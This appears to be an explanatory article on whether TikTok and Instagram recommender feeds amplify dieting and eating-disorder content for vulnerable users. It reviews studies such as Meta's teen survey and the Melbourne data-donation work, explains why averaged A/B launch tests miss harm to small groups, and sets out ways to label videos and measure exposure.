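Posts that promote eating disorders also appear in forums devoted to recovery. *A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2023) applied a purpose-built classifier to 447 posts from Reddit recovery forums. The classifier labelled 128 of them (29%) as promoting eating disorders. Some of these labels may be wrong, but earlier studies also found such material in recovery communities. A recommender that treated everything in these forums as safe would therefore recommend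 some harmful posts, while one that relied on the classifier might hide helpful ones.

Viewing habits can also link the two, because many systems recommend what similar users have watched. If Ruth and others like her watch the pizza video and then a video about eating as little as possible, the system learns that the two share an audience. It may then offer the second video to Leila, who came only for the first. Saukko's *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* describes people in recovery whose feeds contain both recovery and diet content. The research covers their experiences, and Saukko says it doesn't show that particular videos cause relapse.

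### Does the system only follow demand?

People who see a lot of dieting videos may simply like them, and some research supports this view. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, note that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with more partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Yet records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as through other websites. Automated accounts that accept every suggestion are poor substitutes for real users, who can ignore recommendations.

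The theorists make similar concessions. Jiang and colleagues write that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a change that depends on the user. Kalimeris and colleagues say that the size of the effect is ultimately up to the user.

In the dieting example, the 30% share after ten rounds depends on both the user's interest and the system's response to it. The value of r is a property of the user, and a user with r = 0.9 would never have got a feed full of dieting. But if the feed had ignored viewing time, the share would have stayed at 3% for both users.

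A user's vulnerability can also create the demand. If Ruth looks for calorie lists because she is becoming ill, she was interested in them before the feed responded, and showing her more of them could still make her worse.

A Facebook experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues gives some evidence that feeds can show people more of something than they want. The team found users whose recommended videos had, over a week, averaged more than 25% borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. For 37,000 of them, it multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1, and it left the scores unchanged for a comparison group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material, while its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

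If the feed had already been giving these people what they most wanted, interactions should have fallen, but they rose. This doesn't prove that people preferred the new feed, because they may watch borderline nudity without wanting to like it or comment on it publicly. The published results also don't show whether they looked for such videos elsewhere, and people may respond differently to videos about dieting or sadness.

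Better evidence would compare what users saw with what they would have seen or wanted otherwise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The myth of the algorithm* defines amplification as extra reach relative to a neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. But a random feed reflects what people upload, and it can also influence viewers.

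Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles echo chambers and rabbit holes to feedback loops* suggests breaking the feedback loop into stages and asking a testable question about each. To help answer these questions, an experiment could show randomly chosen users less of one theme for a few weeks, then restore the usual ranking.

| What researchers would check | If the feed only follows demand | If the feed also creates demand |
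|---|---|---|
| Searches for the theme during the reduction | They rise to make up for the missing videos | They rise little, or fall |
| Viewing time per video after the ranking returns to normal | About the same as before | Shorter than before |
| How much of the theme users say they want | No change | They ask for less after the break |

The viewing-time result could be misleading because a theme may seem fresh again after a few weeks away, and searches could be misleading because some people never search and just watch what is in their feed. Researchers would therefore need all three measures, with separate results for people who had been watching the theme heavily. An experiment that only reduces exposure also avoids deliberately showing vulnerable people more of what might hurt them.

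## What do the feeds of real users show?

If feeds respond to people as the dieting example suggests, people who are unhappy with their bodies should see more posts about bodies than others do. Researchers at Meta and at the University of Melbourne have checked this in real users' feeds. Both teams found large differences, but neither could tell how much came from the recommender system and how much from users' existing interests.

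### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether, and how often, they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled what the same teenagers had seen on the app over three months. Reuters revealed this internal study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the full Reuters report.

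The researchers looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent content", which Instagram allows. These posts prominently displayed someone's chest, buttocks or thighs, contained explicit judgement of body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image.

Adjacent content made up 10.5% of the posts seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of those seen by the others. That is 21 posts in every 200, compared with about 7. If teenagers in both groups saw similar numbers of posts, a fifth of the teenagers received about 43% of all the adjacent content. The average for the whole sample would be 4.7%, which would obscure the difference between the groups.

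The gap extended beyond posts about bodies. Content that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering made up 27% of what the unhappier teenagers saw, against 13.6% for their peers. The researchers' examples included fight videos and a drawing of a crying figure. A generally low mood might explain the whole pattern, but an interest in dieting can't easily do so, because a teenager looking for diet tips would have no obvious reason to look for fights as well.

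Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be inappropriate for teenagers. This figure covers all the sensitive categories, not just posts about bodies. It is less damning than it sounds, because Meta built the tools to find posts that break its rules, which these posts did not. The researchers called the result "not necessarily surprising", since Meta had only recently started developing software to detect this kind of material.

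Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He also said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers. That may have done little to reduce adjacent content, much of which Instagram may not restrict by age.

The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the material made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who felt bad sought it out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that people get much of what they see from the feed rather than from searching. But a teenager's own follows and viewing also shape her feed.

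Another difficulty is that Meta grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, which may depend on what they saw there. Suppose two girls are equally confident, and chance fills one girl's feed with bikini photos. She is then more likely to be among the 223, even if she was not vulnerable before and never looked for such photos.

### People with eating disorders on TikTok

Sorting people by diagnosis reduces this problem, because one month's feed is unlikely to have caused an illness that was already diagnosed. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, with 49 healthy people. It analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered to them over one month. The participants downloaded their TikTok records and gave them to the researchers, a method known as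 data donation.

*How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the main results.

| Type of video | Extra videos for people with eating disorders | As a multiple of what healthy users received |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| "Toxic" eating-disorder videos, similar to pro-anorexia material | +4,343% | 44 |

The last row gets the most attention, and people sometimes misquote it. Michigan State University's *Ask the expert* (2026) gives it as "over 4,000 times more", which is about ninety times too high. Much of the toxic material in that row probably broke TikTok's rules, so the dieting row matters more for permitted content. The gap there is fourfold, which is still large.

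*TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a research review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), says that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. Likes therefore can't explain most of the gap. Viewing time might, but TikTok's downloadable records omit how long someone watched each video, according to Particle.news' *Washington Post Study*. The records therefore don't directly show the interest of a person who lingers on dieting videos without liking them.

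A small difference in viewing could produce the gap in the table. In the simple model of the feedback loop, when a user watches dieting videos 30% longer than others, those videos grow from 3% to 13% of the feed in six rounds, which is about the same gap.

As with the depressed teenagers in the 100-day study, time spent did not distinguish the two groups, but the people with eating disorders said they found it much harder to stop using TikTok. Shaveet and colleagues disclose that one of the researchers, Scott Griffiths, has advised both companies whose feeds are discussed here, TikTok for pay and Meta without pay.

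### Recovery videos in the same feeds

*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Melbourne group, examines recovery content in a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders, probably the same participants as in the group's earlier work. The researchers used hashtags, including deliberately misspelt ones, to find videos about recovery and videos promoting eating disorders.

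The average participant received 5,871 videos, of which 139 were about recovery and 39 promoted eating disorders. Few participants were close to that average of 39. Half received fewer than 14 videos promoting eating disorders, while such videos made up a fifth of one person's feed. That feed accounts for about 40% of the group's average exposure share, which was 1.2%. If healthy users' share were one forty-fourth of that, it would be 0.03%, or about one video in 3,700. Ratios become very large when the comparison group sees almost nothing, and a few extreme feeds can change them a lot.

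People who received many recovery videos also tended to receive many that promoted eating disorders. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.91, where 1 would mean that participants ranked in the same order on both. The correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos, because heavy users receive more of everything. This fits Golbeck's warning that recommender systems associate the two kinds of content, but doesn't confirm it, because the study didn't check which kind arrived first, and someone who is ill may well watch both.

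The recovery label was again unreliable. About a quarter of the identified videos carried both kinds of hashtag, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. In a separate sample of 250 posts with recovery hashtags, half contained something that could reinforce the illness, such as calorie counts or "before and after" pictures.

Participants who received more of these videos did not have measurably worse or better symptoms. The 2024 comparison had found more severe symptoms in people whose feeds were more skewed towards its four types of video. The newer result is only weak evidence against that finding, because with 42 participants the study had only a 50% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and a 9% chance of detecting a weak one of 0.1. The newer study also left out ordinary dieting and exercise videos.

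### What happens after one video

Comparing groups shows who sees more of a theme, but not how a feed changes from hour to hour. The Washington Post collected TikTok histories from nearly 900 American users, covering 14.8 million videos, and sorted the videos into topics by the words spoken or shown in them. The newspaper used real histories because earlier reporting had relied on small samples or on automated accounts that imitate people, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'*.

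*TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Post's article, explains the method. For each mental-health video, the journalists counted the other mental-health videos among the fifty before it and the fifty after it. They averaged the difference separately for videos that users watched almost to the end and videos that they skipped. If watching one video added 1.1 mental-health videos to the next fifty, for example, and skipping one removed 0.5, it would take 2.2 skips to undo one viewing. The Post found that it took 2.2 skips for mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics.

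The method compares each user with the same user a moment earlier, so a lasting interest in mental health can't produce this result, but a passing one can. Someone having a bad evening might watch one video about anxiety to the end and then linger on the next four, and the calculation would attribute the increase to the first video although all five had caused it. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that a topic may become sticky because users want it only some of the time. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its recommendations work.

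A sticky topic isn't necessarily harmful, either. One user, Amy Russell, saw videos about ADHD that led her to a diagnosis and treatment. Then she couldn't get rid of them, and about one in eleven videos in her feed concerned mental health. Another user, Kailey Stephen-Lane, stopped using TikTok for a while because videos about obsessive-compulsive disorder were making her symptoms worse. She said that pressing "not interested" no longer seemed to work. The Post's keywords would put both women's videos under the same topic.

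### Who donates, and what the records lack

People who donate their data may not be typical users. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users to donate theirs. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of them never came back, most likely because of privacy worries. At most one in seven of those invited took part. People who are ashamed of what is in their feed may be especially reluctant to share it.

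Some videos also disappear before researchers can study them. TikTok's records contain links, which researchers must visit to learn what each video was. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which collected 100 donated histories, had to exclude any video that was no longer public. If harmful videos are more likely to be deleted, donated data will understate how many people saw them. Meta can avoid this problem because it has its own records.

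A viewing history doesn't show why someone watched. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 young British adults with experience of disordered eating. Some described watching a single recovery video and then being shown a run of harmful ones, but morbid curiosity was also a theme, so some of the viewing was willing. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, 27 British teenagers brought screenshots of their recommendations to interviews. They understood quite well how the feeds worked but still felt they had little control over them. Interviews like these make it plausible that people watch harmful content both willingly and unwillingly, but they can't show how common either is.

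Following people over time helps show whether changes in their feeds or their symptoms come first. In a nine-week study described in the Melbourne review, young women with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with TikTok videos about restrictive eating. This suggests that prior interest accounts for part of the gap. The Melbourne group planned a longer study, to run from August 2025 to August 2026. According to NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*, it combines 28 daily surveys with six monthly uploads of TikTok data from people with eating disorders. Such data could show whether a person's feed changes before their symptoms do, but something else, such as a stressful month at school, could still change both.

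### An experiment that could separate the causes

An experiment would have to switch off the system's response to each user to separate the system's part from the user's. Researchers would first ask teenagers how they feel about their bodies in general, without mentioning Instagram, and divide them into two groups by their answers. A random half of each group would keep the usual ranking. For the other half, the system would ignore each user's history when recommending posts about bodies, and would recommend no more such posts than it does to users with no particular interest in the subject. Everyone could still search and follow accounts as before.

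The table uses Meta's figures for the usual ranking and invented ones for the two possible results.

| Exposure share | Usual ranking | History ignored, if users' own choices cause most of the gap | History ignored, if the ranking causes most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers unhappy with their bodies | 10.5% | 9.5% | 4% |
| Other teenagers | 3.3% | 3% | 3% |
| Gap | 7.2 points | 6.5 points | 1 point |

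A gap of 6.5 points would mean that changing the recommendations does little, because these teenagers mostly find the posts through searches and the accounts they follow. A gap of 1 point would mean that most of the difference depends on how the system responds to them, so the company could remove most of it by changing the ranking, although prior interest would still play a part.

The system might have contributed even to a gap of 6.5 points, because a girl may follow an account today that Instagram recommended to her last year. Kruger and colleagues suggest collecting data from people who are new to TikTok. Running the experiment on new users would avoid most of the effect of past recommendations, though new users may not behave like established ones.

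The same experiment could test for harm by asking about body image again at the end, but this would take far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,570 unhappy teenagers in each half. If one teenager in five qualifies, as in Meta's survey, the researchers would have to screen about 16,000. Meta could do this fairly easily, but a university team could not, and it also has no access to the ranking.

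Outside researchers can use test accounts to study how the system responds, as *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) did, but test accounts can't show whether a feed harms someone's body image. A newer option is to study real teenagers, because in December 2026 Instagram gave American teenagers a way to opt out of its algorithm under a legal settlement, which Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Comparing those who opt out with those who don't would mislead, because teenagers who are already worried about their feeds may be the most likely to opt out. Researchers could instead encourage a randomly chosen half of their volunteers to opt out, then compare everyone they encouraged with everyone they didn't. Some would ignore the encouragement, which would make the measured effect smaller, so this study would need even more participants.

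## Why do ordinary launch tests miss the harm?

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It estimates that each platform with more than ten million monthly users runs between 10,000 and over 100,000 randomised experiments a year. These tests are good at measuring how a change affects clicks and visits. But a change can make Ruth's feed much worse and still pass, even if the team reads every figure correctly.

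### A doubling that looks like an improvement

Suppose a platform tests a new ranking model and measures the exposure share of dieting videos. The share doubles for the 2% of users who were already drawn to the theme and falls slightly for everyone else.

| | Share before | Share after | Dieting videos in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of users | 5% | 10% | 10 → 20 |
| The other 98% | 1% | 0.89% | 2 → 1.78 |
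| Average | 1.08% | 1.07% | 2.16 → 2.14 |

The new average is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.89%, or about 1.07%. On a dashboard that shows only this average, the change looks like a small improvement.

At two hundred videos an evening, most people see one fewer dieting video every four or five evenings. The 2% see ten more every evening. If a million people get the new model, 20,000 of them will see that increase.

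The majority is 49 times as large, so a fall of just over a tenth in its share is enough to hide the doubling. The pattern is also plausible, because a model that gets better at predicting viewing will move dieting videos away from people who skip them and towards people who watch them.

*Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on A/B test design, makes the general point that a positive average effect can hide harm to some groups of people. ATE stands for "average treatment effect", which most tests aim to estimate.

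This example is generous to the platform, because it assumes that the team measures dieting videos at all.

### Compulsive viewing counts as success

Suppose the extra videos keep the same 2% of users on the app for 10% longer, and nobody else's habits change. If everyone started with the same viewing time, average viewing time rises by 0.2%, and the test counts as a success.

Watch time can't distinguish people who are enjoying themselves from people who can't stop. Participants in the user study in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) described being caught in a stream of distressing videos while the app recorded their viewing as positive engagement. Similarly, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, an internal Meta study found that people reacted more to posts that cause outrage than to other posts, and that the company's algorithms treated these reactions as a sign that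 people wanted more.

Some teams look instead at whether people keep coming back. *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham's article for the Integrity Institute, reports that people return more often in the long run when their feed ranks posts by predicted engagement than when it shows them in order of posting. This counts in favour of such feeds, since people tend to abandon products they find worthless, but people also return to things they wish they could give up. *Bonsai* (2025) cites several studies that link engagement-driven feeds to addictive use and to use that people later regret.

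A change can score well on a success measure while working against its own purpose. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling users to go to bed. The platform showed these clips more often between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. A launch test based on time spent would have counted this as a great success, even though the clips were meant to get users to sleep.

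Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an unmet demand for celebrity videos, which the recommender system then learned to meet. If they are right, some users liked their feed better but also slept less.

### Safety measures that count violations

Many platforms also track safety in their tests, but often by counting rule violations, such as views of banned posts. A permitted dieting video adds nothing to this count, no matter who sees it or how often.

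The violation rate can even fall while the harm grows. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 views are of banned posts. If a new model leads vulnerable users to watch another 500 permitted dieting videos, the rate becomes 10 out of 10,500, or about 9.5 per 10,000. The team could report that the violation rate fell by about 5%.

TikTok's review of one teenager's feed illustrates how much such a count can leave out. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), which describes Bloomberg's reporting on a confidential company document. Almost 10% of the videos broke the rules, and another 73% broke none but had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles.

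That is about 5,500 permitted videos and 750 violations. That many violations in one feed should have been a warning, but counting only violations would have left out nearly nine-tenths of this material. Some of the permitted videos may have been harmless or even comforting, and the review can't establish what part the feed played in his death.

The people who build the ranking may not look at what the posts contain. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC, "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." Ding compared this to a carmaker's engine team relying on another team to build good brakes. But a safety team whose job is to remove banned posts has no reason to act on permitted ones. Ding also noticed borderline posts that appeared only after users had been browsing for a while, so a check of the first few videos in a feed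 would have missed them. TikTok called the claims in the BBC's report fabricated.

### What a two-week test can't show

Most experiments at 13 organisations lasted two weeks or less, according to 2019 research that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Companies have some reason to trust tests this short. When Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests, the two-week and two-month results led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. Microsoft looked for a test in which a clear gain had turned into a clear loss, or the reverse, and couldn't find one.

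However, these comparisons use the companies' own measures of success. Two weeks of data may predict two months of viewing very well without showing how viewers feel.

The exceptions also matter, because they often involve the quality of what a feed shows. Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, the worse feed would probably have done better in a two-week test.

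Ranking changes are particularly slow to affect how often people return. Participants in the workshop said that the effect of a ranking change on daily users of social media takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, a two-week test captures only about 28% of its final size.

Repetition can also build up slowly. In the earlier example, a feedback loop raised dieting videos from 3% of the feed to 30% in ten rounds. If a new system sets off the same loop and each round takes a week, dieting videos will make up only 5% of the feed when a two-week test ends. The one-week round is an assumption, but any slow loop would cause the same problem.

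The sleep reminders had a delayed effect of this kind. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended, apparently because the system had learned from people's reactions to the clips. Luo and colleagues, who followed users for two months, argue that standard tests miss this sort of adaptation.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes another limitation of testing on a small share of users. If 1% of users have the new system, the other 99% still produce data under the old one, and video creators still respond to the old one. If the new system favours dieting videos, creators may start making more of them once it reaches everyone. The paper is mostly about benefits that small tests underestimate, but small tests could underestimate harms for the same reason.

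Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests also include too many heavy users and can miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. Kailey Stephen-Lane took a break from TikTok because of the videos it showed her, so a test run during that break would have missed her.

### Traits that nobody recorded

A team could avoid the averaging problem by looking at the 2% separately, but it usually doesn't know who they are. Platforms tend to know a user's country, device, stated age and past activity, but generally not whether the user has an eating disorder or lost their father last month.

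Breaking the results down by the traits they do know may not help. If the 2% are spread evenly across countries and age groups, the average falls from 1.08% to 1.07% in every group, so even twenty breakdowns would all look reassuring.

Suppose instead that half the affected users are under 18, and that under-18s make up a tenth of all users. Then one in ten under-18s is affected, and the average share for under-18s rises from 1.4% to 1.8%. The team could see that something had gone wrong, but the rise of 0.4 points would look minor, even though the share for the affected under-18s rose by 5 points.

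Past viewing is a better guide to who is affected, and platforms already record it. But segmenting users this way would still group Leila and Ruth together, because they watch the same videos.

### Growth comes first in the launch decision

Companies typically build measures of growth and revenue first and add measures of safety later. This affects launches, according to Progressive Hub's *understand integrity work in social media companies to make them change*. Each team has its own measures, but the company also judges every team's experiments by a shared set, mostly of growth and engagement.

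In New Public's *The case for integrity workers*, Sahar Massachi, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, describes what happens to safety changes. The safety team tests its idea on some users, and if growth or engagement falls, even by an amount that could be due to chance, the company probably won't let the team launch it. A director of growth doesn't have to step in to forbid the change.

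A team that wants to recommend fewer dieting videos therefore has to show that engagement will hold up, but a team that wants to raise engagement doesn't have to show that vulnerable users won't see more of those videos.

The safety team also starts at a disadvantage. If a feed already ranks posts by predicted engagement, almost any other order will reduce predicted engagement. Those predictions can be wrong, as in the Facebook experiment where people interacted more after the company showed them less borderline nudity.

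Staff may have personal reasons to care more about growth. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says in *Better Feeds* that companies often tie employees' performance ratings closely to engagement. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram's wellbeing team, gave similar evidence in August 2026 at a trial brought by four American states against Meta over child safety. He said that reviews and pay for people who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users those products had and how long the users stayed, and that "safety was an afterthought" (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

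Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that managers had expected one team to launch something that would raise engagement instead of working on safety, and that some colleagues feared for their jobs if they couldn't launch it quickly. Matt Motyl, another former Meta researcher, told the BBC that safety staff couldn't launch a protection on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, unless the teams in charge of Reels agreed. Those teams had a reason to refuse, because toxic posts got more engagement.

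TikTok has also weighed safety against measurement. In 2022 it was withholding a safeguard against repeated harmful themes from about 10% of its American users. In a company document quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), TikTok called this decision "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the safeguard affected the number of people using the app each day. US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to TikTok asking it to list every measure it had used to judge the experiment and to say whether it had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of the effect on engagement. TikTok says it is deeply committed to its users' safety and continues to invest in it.

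Most of this evidence comes from former employees who publicly criticise their old companies, and some of it is old, since Béjar left Meta in 2021. Meta denies that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for money. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar agreed under cross-examination that the safety teams were full of capable people and had solved none of the problems they worked on. Some of the failures may therefore have happened because the work is difficult. Still, people from several teams describe much the same incentives, and those incentives would make a harmful change easier to launch even if nobody intended harm.

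### The case for averages

Companies also have legitimate reasons for relying on averages, including speed. A platform that runs 100,000 tests a year finishes about 270 a day. Checking twenty segments in each would produce nearly 5,500 extra results a day. Software can do the calculations, but someone still has to decide how to respond to the alarms. Delays can also hurt users, because some of the waiting changes would improve their feeds or protect them.

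Many of the alarms would also be false. Teams commonly accept a 5% risk that chance alone will make a comparison look significant. If a change had no effect on anyone, and the comparisons were independent, checking twenty segments would still produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Chance can also make a change look beneficial, so a team that searches through enough segments will eventually find one where its favoured project seems to have worked.

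Statisticians can correct for this. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the twenty segments is tested at 0.25%. This prevents most false alarms but also makes real harm harder to detect, especially in a small group. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the proportion of alarms that are false. *K-Anonymous A/B Testing* (2025) suggests it may suit segments that will get a follow-up test, because a false alarm then matters little.

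False alarms are therefore a good reason to test again before cancelling a launch, but a weaker reason to ignore segments. A team could also reduce false alarms by choosing a few segments in advance. Testing four segments instead of twenty lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to 19%, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

Privacy is harder to deal with. To report separate results for people with eating disorders, a company has to record or guess who they are. A guess may be wrong, and a correct one could leak or help an advertiser sell diet pills. K-anonymity offers partial protection. The company reports results only for groups of at least k people, so that nobody can pick out an individual. But the company would still have data on who has an eating disorder.

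The objection is weaker for groups of users defined by what they watch, because the ranking system already uses viewing history to choose the next video. Companies can also ask users directly, which is how Meta's researchers learned which of the 1,149 teenagers in their study felt bad about their bodies.

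## What should be measured, and for which users?

A team may worry that its new ranking model will show too many dieting videos to users who are harmed by them. To test this, the team has to decide what counts as a dieting video, how to measure the amount shown, what to compare it with, how to find out whether users mind, and whose feeds to check. It should write these decisions down before the test starts, so that it can't later pick a measure that makes the model look good.

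### Labelling the videos

The first step is to define the harmful content in a way that two people would apply consistently. *BigTokDetect* (Chu, Pawar et al., 2025) gives such a definition for videos that promote "bigorexia", an informal name for muscle dysmorphia, a preoccupation with not being muscular enough. These videos are hard to define because many look like ordinary fitness advice.

The researchers spent 40 hours collecting 500 TikTok videos and noting what recurred in them. They drafted categories from these notes, psychiatric diagnostic criteria and existing questionnaires, then revised the draft with clinical experts. The final version has five categories, such as food and exercise, and eighteen subcategories, such as rigid food rules and steroids. Each has a definition, sample videos and advice on recognising problematic content.

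Sixteen experts, including clinical psychologists and social workers, then labelled about 2,200 videos. Two of them judged each video separately. If they disagreed substantially, they discussed the video and labelled it again. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

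If two people agree on 80% of videos and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.6. For the broad category, the experts' kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 across batches of videos before discussion and from 0.78 to 0.94 afterwards. For the exact subcategory, the range rose from 0.43–0.69 to 0.58–0.81.

They agreed less about how harmful a video was. On a five-point scale, the two ratings differed by more than a point for about 30% of videos. A team can therefore count videos on a theme more reliably than it can count "severe" ones.

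People can't label every video on a platform, so a classifier has to extend their labels to the rest. The best model that Chu and colleagues tested chose the right broad category for 82.9% of videos. The best result for subcategories was 69.0%. When two experts still disagreed after discussion, the researchers picked a label at random, so some of the answers counted as errors may match the label that one of the experts chose. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may score higher, but better models won't resolve the disagreements between experts.

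The classifier also needs video and sound, not just text. About 60% of the videos contained no intelligible speech, and combining all three improved results by 5–15% over text alone. Shaveet and colleagues describe a video that shows an empty bowl, with the word "breakfast" on the screen, a slow song about wanting a perfect body and the hashtag "#3D". Each part is harmless on its own, but the combination promotes an eating disorder to anyone who knows that "3D" is code for "ED".

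Codes like this change quickly. Pictures of K-pop stars were rarely associated with eating disorders before the early 2020s, but now many videos pair them with weight targets. Shaveet and colleagues therefore want to keep the labels up to date with help from people who see these videos in their own feeds, who can explain the codes, and clinicians, who can judge whether the decoded message encourages illness. Their proposal concerns videos that openly promote eating disorders. Adjacent content is less likely to use codes, because its makers have no ban to evade, but fashions in dieting advice change too.

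Researchers often use hashtags to find videos to label, but Shaveet, Viranda and Choudhury warn in *EDTT* that this can produce irrelevant or unrepresentative samples. A platform can do better by randomly sampling the videos its users saw. It should also set some labelled videos aside for the final check, because testing a classifier on the videos used to adjust it will overstate its accuracy. Before applying their classifier to 43,040 videos, Bickham and colleagues checked it against 200 videos that other researchers had labelled. With 200 videos, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

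### How labelling errors distort a test

In Chu and colleagues' test, each category made up a sixth of the videos. Dieting videos are much rarer in most feeds, which makes false alarms a bigger problem.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of dieting videos and wrongly flags 2% of other videos. If dieting videos make up 1% of the feed, it correctly flags 0.8% of the feed and wrongly flags another 1.98%. The dashboard then shows 2.78% of the feed as dieting videos, but about seven in ten of those videos aren't about dieting.

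If a new ranking model doubles the true share to 2%, the dashboard figure rises only to 3.56%. A doubling then looks like an increase of 28%. The team can correct for this if it knows the error rates:

**true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

In this example, the corrected figure is (3.56 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 2%. The correction works only if the classifier's error rates are the same for both versions of the feed. They could differ if, for instance, a new model recommends more cooking videos, which the classifier often mislabels as dieting. People should therefore check a fresh sample from each version by hand.

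### Measuring exposure

Before calculating exposure share, the team has to decide whether to count a video that the user skips after a second. It also needs the number of harmful videos, because the share can fall while the number rises. If a user goes from 20 dieting videos in 200 to 30 in 400, the share falls from 10% to 7.5%, but the user has seen ten more dieting videos.

To measure the most extreme feeds, the team can rank the users in each version of the test by exposure share and average the shares of the top 1%, which is 1,000 people if each version has 100,000 users. In the earlier example, where the overall average hid a doubling for 2% of users, this figure would have risen from 5% to 10%.

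The top 1% should include only users who have watched a minimum number of videos. Someone who sees four videos, two of which happen to be about dieting, has a share of 50%. Requiring at least two hundred videos in the week would exclude most such flukes, though it would also exclude light users.

Two users can see the same share of videos on a theme but in quite different orders. If 40 of 200 videos are about dieting, they might appear as every fifth video or in one unbroken block. The longest run of dieting videos is one in the first case and 40 in the second. In a random order, it would typically be about three.

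The longest run has a weakness as a measure, because a single cat video ends a run. A feed with one cat video after every nine dieting videos is 90% dieting, but its longest run is only nine. Counting the most dieting videos in any fifty consecutive videos avoids this problem, and gives 45 for that feed.

The last measure of exposure is change over time, such as the difference between a user's share in the first week and in the fourth. It can reveal a feedback loop before the share becomes large. But if a team follows the users who were in the top 1% in the first week, their share will probably fall even if the ranking does nothing to help them, because some were there only because of an unusual week. The same will happen to the top 1% on the old version, so the useful figure is the difference between the two falls.

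### Amplification compared with what?

A share of 12% may be alarming for one user and normal for another. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) defines a measure that compares a user's recommendations with that user's own history:

**Amplification@k = (share of the top k recommendations with a label ÷ share of the user's history with that label) − 1**

k is the number of recommendations the team examines, such as the first hundred. If 4% of a user's history and 12% of the recommendations are about dieting, the result is 12 ÷ 4 − 1 = 2, or +200%. Zero means the two shares are equal, and a negative result means the theme makes up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the user's history.

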